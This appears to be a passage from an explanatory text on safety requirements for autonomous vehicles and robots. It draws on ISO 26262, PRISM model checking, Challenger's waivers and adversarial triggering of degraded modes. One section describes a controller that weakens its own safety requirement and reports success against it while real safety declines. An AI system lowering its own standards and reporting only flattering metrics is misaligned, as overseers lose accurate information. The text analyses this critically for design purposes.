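ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, also limits how long a vehicle is exposed to risk after a fault. Some vehicles can't reach a safe state immediately, because they first have to steer to the roadside. The 2018 edition calls this period emergency operation. Engineers have to specify how long it can last without unreasonable risk, and the vehicle has to reach a safe state within that time.

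The steer-by-wire car in Stolte and colleagues' example shows why the limit matters. Suppose either of its two motors can steer the car alone, and each fails independently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. One or the other then fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. After that, the surviving motor has a probability of about 10⁻⁵ × *T* of failing within the next *T* hours. The car therefore loses its steering at an average rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *T* per hour.

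For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 gives a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures. A car that stops safely within six minutes of the first failure uses 0.2 per cent of that allowance. If the owner keeps driving for 50 hours with a warning lamp lit, the car uses all of it. Software that prevents the car from starting another trip enforces the limit, whereas the owner can ignore a lamp.

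The calculation also underestimates the risk that the second motor will fail. That motor now does the work of two and may overheat, and whatever damaged the first motor may have damaged it too.

### Comparing weaker requirements before deployment

Designers can also estimate in advance how much a weaker requirement would help. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) models a home robot that assists a person with memory loss, who wanders unpredictably around a seven-by-seven grid. The designer can set the robot's maximum speed from 1 to 6 and the time limit for assisting the person from 1 to 10 cycles. Raising either limit weakens the specification. The 60 resulting specifications form a lattice, like Herlihy and Wing's specifications for the print queue.

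Morse and colleagues compared the specifications using PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a requirement is to hold. The model assigns a probability to each of the person's movements and leaves the robot free to choose its own. For each specification, PRISM finds the choices that give the robot the best chance of meeting it, then reports that chance for the least favourable starting state. Each check took between ten seconds and a minute, so checking all 60 specifications for one battery level would take at most an hour.

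The strictest specification, speed 1 within one cycle, never worked. With more than five units of battery charge, Morse and colleagues found three workable compromises: speed 4 within four cycles, speed 3 within five, and speed 2 within six. None of these is weaker than another, so the lattice can't be used to choose between them. The researchers preferred speed 2 because a slower robot is safer around a person.

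At a lower charge, the list includes only the two faster options. The robot uses one unit of charge per move and the slowest option allows the most moves, so a low battery can rule out that option, which is the safest for the person. A designer who considered speed and battery charge separately might miss this.

Morse and colleagues also suggest looking for a "cliff edge", a speed limit above which success is almost certain. Raising the limit further would add risk and gain very little.

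PRISM calculated the robot's chance of completing its task, not its chance of hurting someone. The model excluded moves that would cause an immediate collision, so the results don't measure how much danger each increase in speed adds. They also assume the robot always makes the best available choice. Morse and colleagues describe the calculated probability as guaranteed whatever the circumstances, but a real robot could fall below it if its controller chooses less well or if the person moves differently from the modelled one.

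### When a system can lower its own standard

A controller that can weaken its safety requirement can report success while safety declines. Suppose a delivery robot should keep 5 m from pedestrians, and its software may reduce this distance when streets are crowded. The designers consider anything under 3.5 m unacceptable, but the software does not enforce that minimum. The table gives the robustness value, here the spare distance in metres, measured against the original 5 m, the reduced distance and the 3.5 m minimum.

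| Month | Requirement in force | Smallest distance recorded | Against the requirement in force | Against the original 5 m | Against the 3.5 m minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m | 5.2 m | +0.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| 2 | 4 m | 4.2 m | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 3 m | 3.2 m | +0.2 | −1.8 | −0.3 |

By the third month, the robot has broken its minimal requirement, but a manager who sees only the fourth column will conclude that nothing has changed.

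A separate component that the controller cannot modify has to enforce the minimum distance that any relaxed requirement may allow. Where possible, that component should measure the distance with its own sensor, since a faulty shared sensor would give both it and the controller wrong readings. Reports should give results against the original requirement, the minimum, and the requirement in force.

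Designers also have to define in advance when a requirement counts as infeasible. Uber's software classed the Tempe collision as unavoidable only because Uber had restricted how hard it could brake. If the controller itself determines when a requirement is infeasible, a fixed minimum level of safety will not prevent it from dropping all the requirements above that minimum too early.

The people who set an outside limit can also relax it. Time-limited dispatch handles this risk fairly well, because airlines and manufacturers need EASA's approval to change the time limits, and someone has to compare failures in service with the predictions behind those limits.

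EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 03-2005* records how manufacturers influenced the limits. Rolls-Royce pointed out that recent certifications had justified more than 125 hours for short-time faults, and EASA agreed that it had accepted figures such as 300 hours with adequate justification. EASA had also proposed requiring a million hours of service before a control system counted as mature. Rolls-Royce asked why this was better than the FAA's 250,000, and EASA adopted the lower figure. Both changes favoured the industry, and Rolls-Royce had a financial interest in them. But it had to give its reasons to a regulator that could refuse, and anyone can read the exchange. When a controller lowers a threshold, there is no such record unless its designers require one.

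### When a relaxation becomes routine

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but engineers had found eroded ones after several earlier flights.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the US president, traced how NASA had come to accept this. In 1982 NASA stopped treating the second O-ring as a reliable backup, and in 1983 it waived its requirement for one. In July 1985, after an O-ring had failed to seal, the manager of the booster project placed a constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's last launch did not know about the constraint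 or the waivers.

Each safe return of the Space Shuttle made the next waiver easier to justify. When an O-ring had eroded through a third of its radius, NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that erosion was a sign of something wrong with the design. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of such warning signs the normalisation of deviance.

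The shuttle's record of 24 flights without losing a crew was weak evidence of safety. If each flight had carried a one in ten risk of disaster, there would still have been an 8 per cent chance that all 24 would be safe.

The same habit can develop much faster in an autonomous system, because the system can relax a requirement thousands of times without anyone signing a waiver. Its operator should therefore log the cause and duration of every relaxation, and how close the system came to its minimum. If designers allowed for 8 hours of degraded operation a year and a vehicle has used 4 by the end of February, they have reason to investigate before anything goes wrong.

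Both the number of relaxations and their total length need limits. Eight hours in the degraded mode could be one long stay or 480 stays of one minute. One long stay suggests a slow repair, while hundreds of short ones suggest that the trigger is too sensitive or that the normal requirement doesn't suit the vehicle's operating conditions.

The limit needs an automatic consequence as well as a log. NASA recorded the erosion from flight to flight but kept launching. Under time-limited dispatch, the aircraft stays on the ground when its hours run out. NASA's launch constraint should have worked the same way, but the person responsible for keeping the boosters flying could lift it. Someone without that responsibility should decide on extensions, and should ask for evidence about the fault itself beyond the last flight's safe return.

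### When someone provokes the degraded mode

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars switched on their hazard lights and waited for somebody to remove the cone. The activists were protesting against plans by Waymo and Cruise to expand their services, and posted videos encouraging others to copy them.

The cars' response was reasonable. Ignoring an object on the bonnet would be more dangerous, because the object might be a person or block a sensor. But the companies had designed the response for rare events, and the activists could trigger it whenever they liked.

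False signals can have a similar effect. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao and colleagues made driving software detect an obstacle that did not exist. In simulations, the car braked suddenly or stayed stopped when it should have moved.

Failure rates mean little against an attacker, because a fault that occurs by chance once in 10,000 hours can occur every day if somebody causes it. The FAA's definition of the external events that a safety analysis covers includes ice, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. An attacker who caused ten minutes of degraded operation a day would use up the 8-hour annual allowance in less than seven weeks. An attacker can also choose the most dangerous moment, or trigger degraded operation in many vehicles at once and cause a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

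If a degraded mode only stops the car, an attacker who triggers it can block a street, but if it relaxes a safety requirement, the attacker can make the car less safe for everyone around it. The parcel vans described earlier keep a shorter safety distance in limited autonomy, so an attacker who forced them into that mode would reduce their margin for error.

Designers should demand stronger evidence before a system relaxes a safety requirement than before it slows down. A van could brake as soon as any sensor reports a problem, but shorten its safety distance only if two different kinds of sensor agree and a remote operator confirms it. The extra checks don't delay braking, but they do make the van slower to get past a real obstruction, which is usually acceptable.

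Designers can also remove degraded modes that a vehicle no longer needs, since an attacker may be able to trigger any mode left in the software. Web browsers once had this problem. When a secure connection failed, they retried it with an older, weaker protocol so that they could still reach outdated servers. In 2014, Google researchers showed that an attacker could cause the failures deliberately and then exploit the weaker protocol. Browser makers responded by removing that protocol.

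### Should safety requirements ever be negotiable?

Chu and Garlan do not recommend their method for non-negotiable requirements such as collision avoidance. Engineers disagree about whether such requirements should have a weaker version.

People who favour fixed requirements can point out that a requirement is often infeasible because of an earlier choice. The wet-road car could not stop within 28 m from 72 km/h, but it could have from 60 km/h. A rule that the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see would have kept "do not touch" feasible for a stationary obstacle. If designers can write a requirement for gentler collisions instead, they have less reason to slow the car down, because slower trips cost the company money every day and collisions are rare.

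The numbers behind a trade-off are also very hard to check. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, operating day and night, more than 340 years. A fixed rule, such as the FAA's ban on designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, has the advantage of not depending on such estimates.

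The case for graded requirements starts with the fact that some collisions are unavoidable. Even at 30 km/h on a dry road, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs more than 4 m to stop. If a child steps out 3 m ahead and there is no room to swerve, every available action violates a requirement never to collide. Full braking would still reduce the impact speed to about 17 km/h, but like the wet-road car, this car needs a weaker requirement that ranks braking above the alternatives. Designers can also test that requirement if they write it beforehand.

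Strict rules can also create other risks. The FAA normally limits the chance that a serious hidden failure is present to one in 1,000, but it accepts a higher chance if meeting the limit would require complicated maintenance between flights. Mechanics are more likely to make a mistake between flights than in a proper maintenance facility, so more frequent checks could make the aircraft less safe.

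Morse and colleagues cite a proposal by Amit Chopra to write requirements as hard constraints whose tolerances depend on the circumstances. Similarly, the US rule for aircraft brakes allows the stopping distance to double, but no more, after a single failure in the brake system. The FAA considers the circumstances of such failures too varied to assign a reliable probability, so it limits the increase in stopping distance instead.

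A hard constraint with a tolerance for each situation is very close to a minimal requirement with stronger ones above it. The remaining disagreement is about who chooses which tolerance or requirement applies, and when. If engineers choose in advance, others can review the choice, but the engineers can't foresee every situation. Software can choose based on the actual situation, but nobody can review its choice before it acts.

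People may also break a requirement more often once they have a weaker one to fall back on. Challenger suggests that this can happen, at least in an organisation under pressure to keep to a schedule. To find out whether it also happens with autonomous vehicles, researchers would need records showing whether fleets relax their requirements more often over time.

Designers can specify a weaker requirement and still count every use of it as a breach of the original one. A car that slows from 30 km/h to 17 km/h before hitting a child may have done the best it could once the child stepped out. Its operator should still have to report the collision and explain why the car was driving that fast where a child could step out 3 m ahead.
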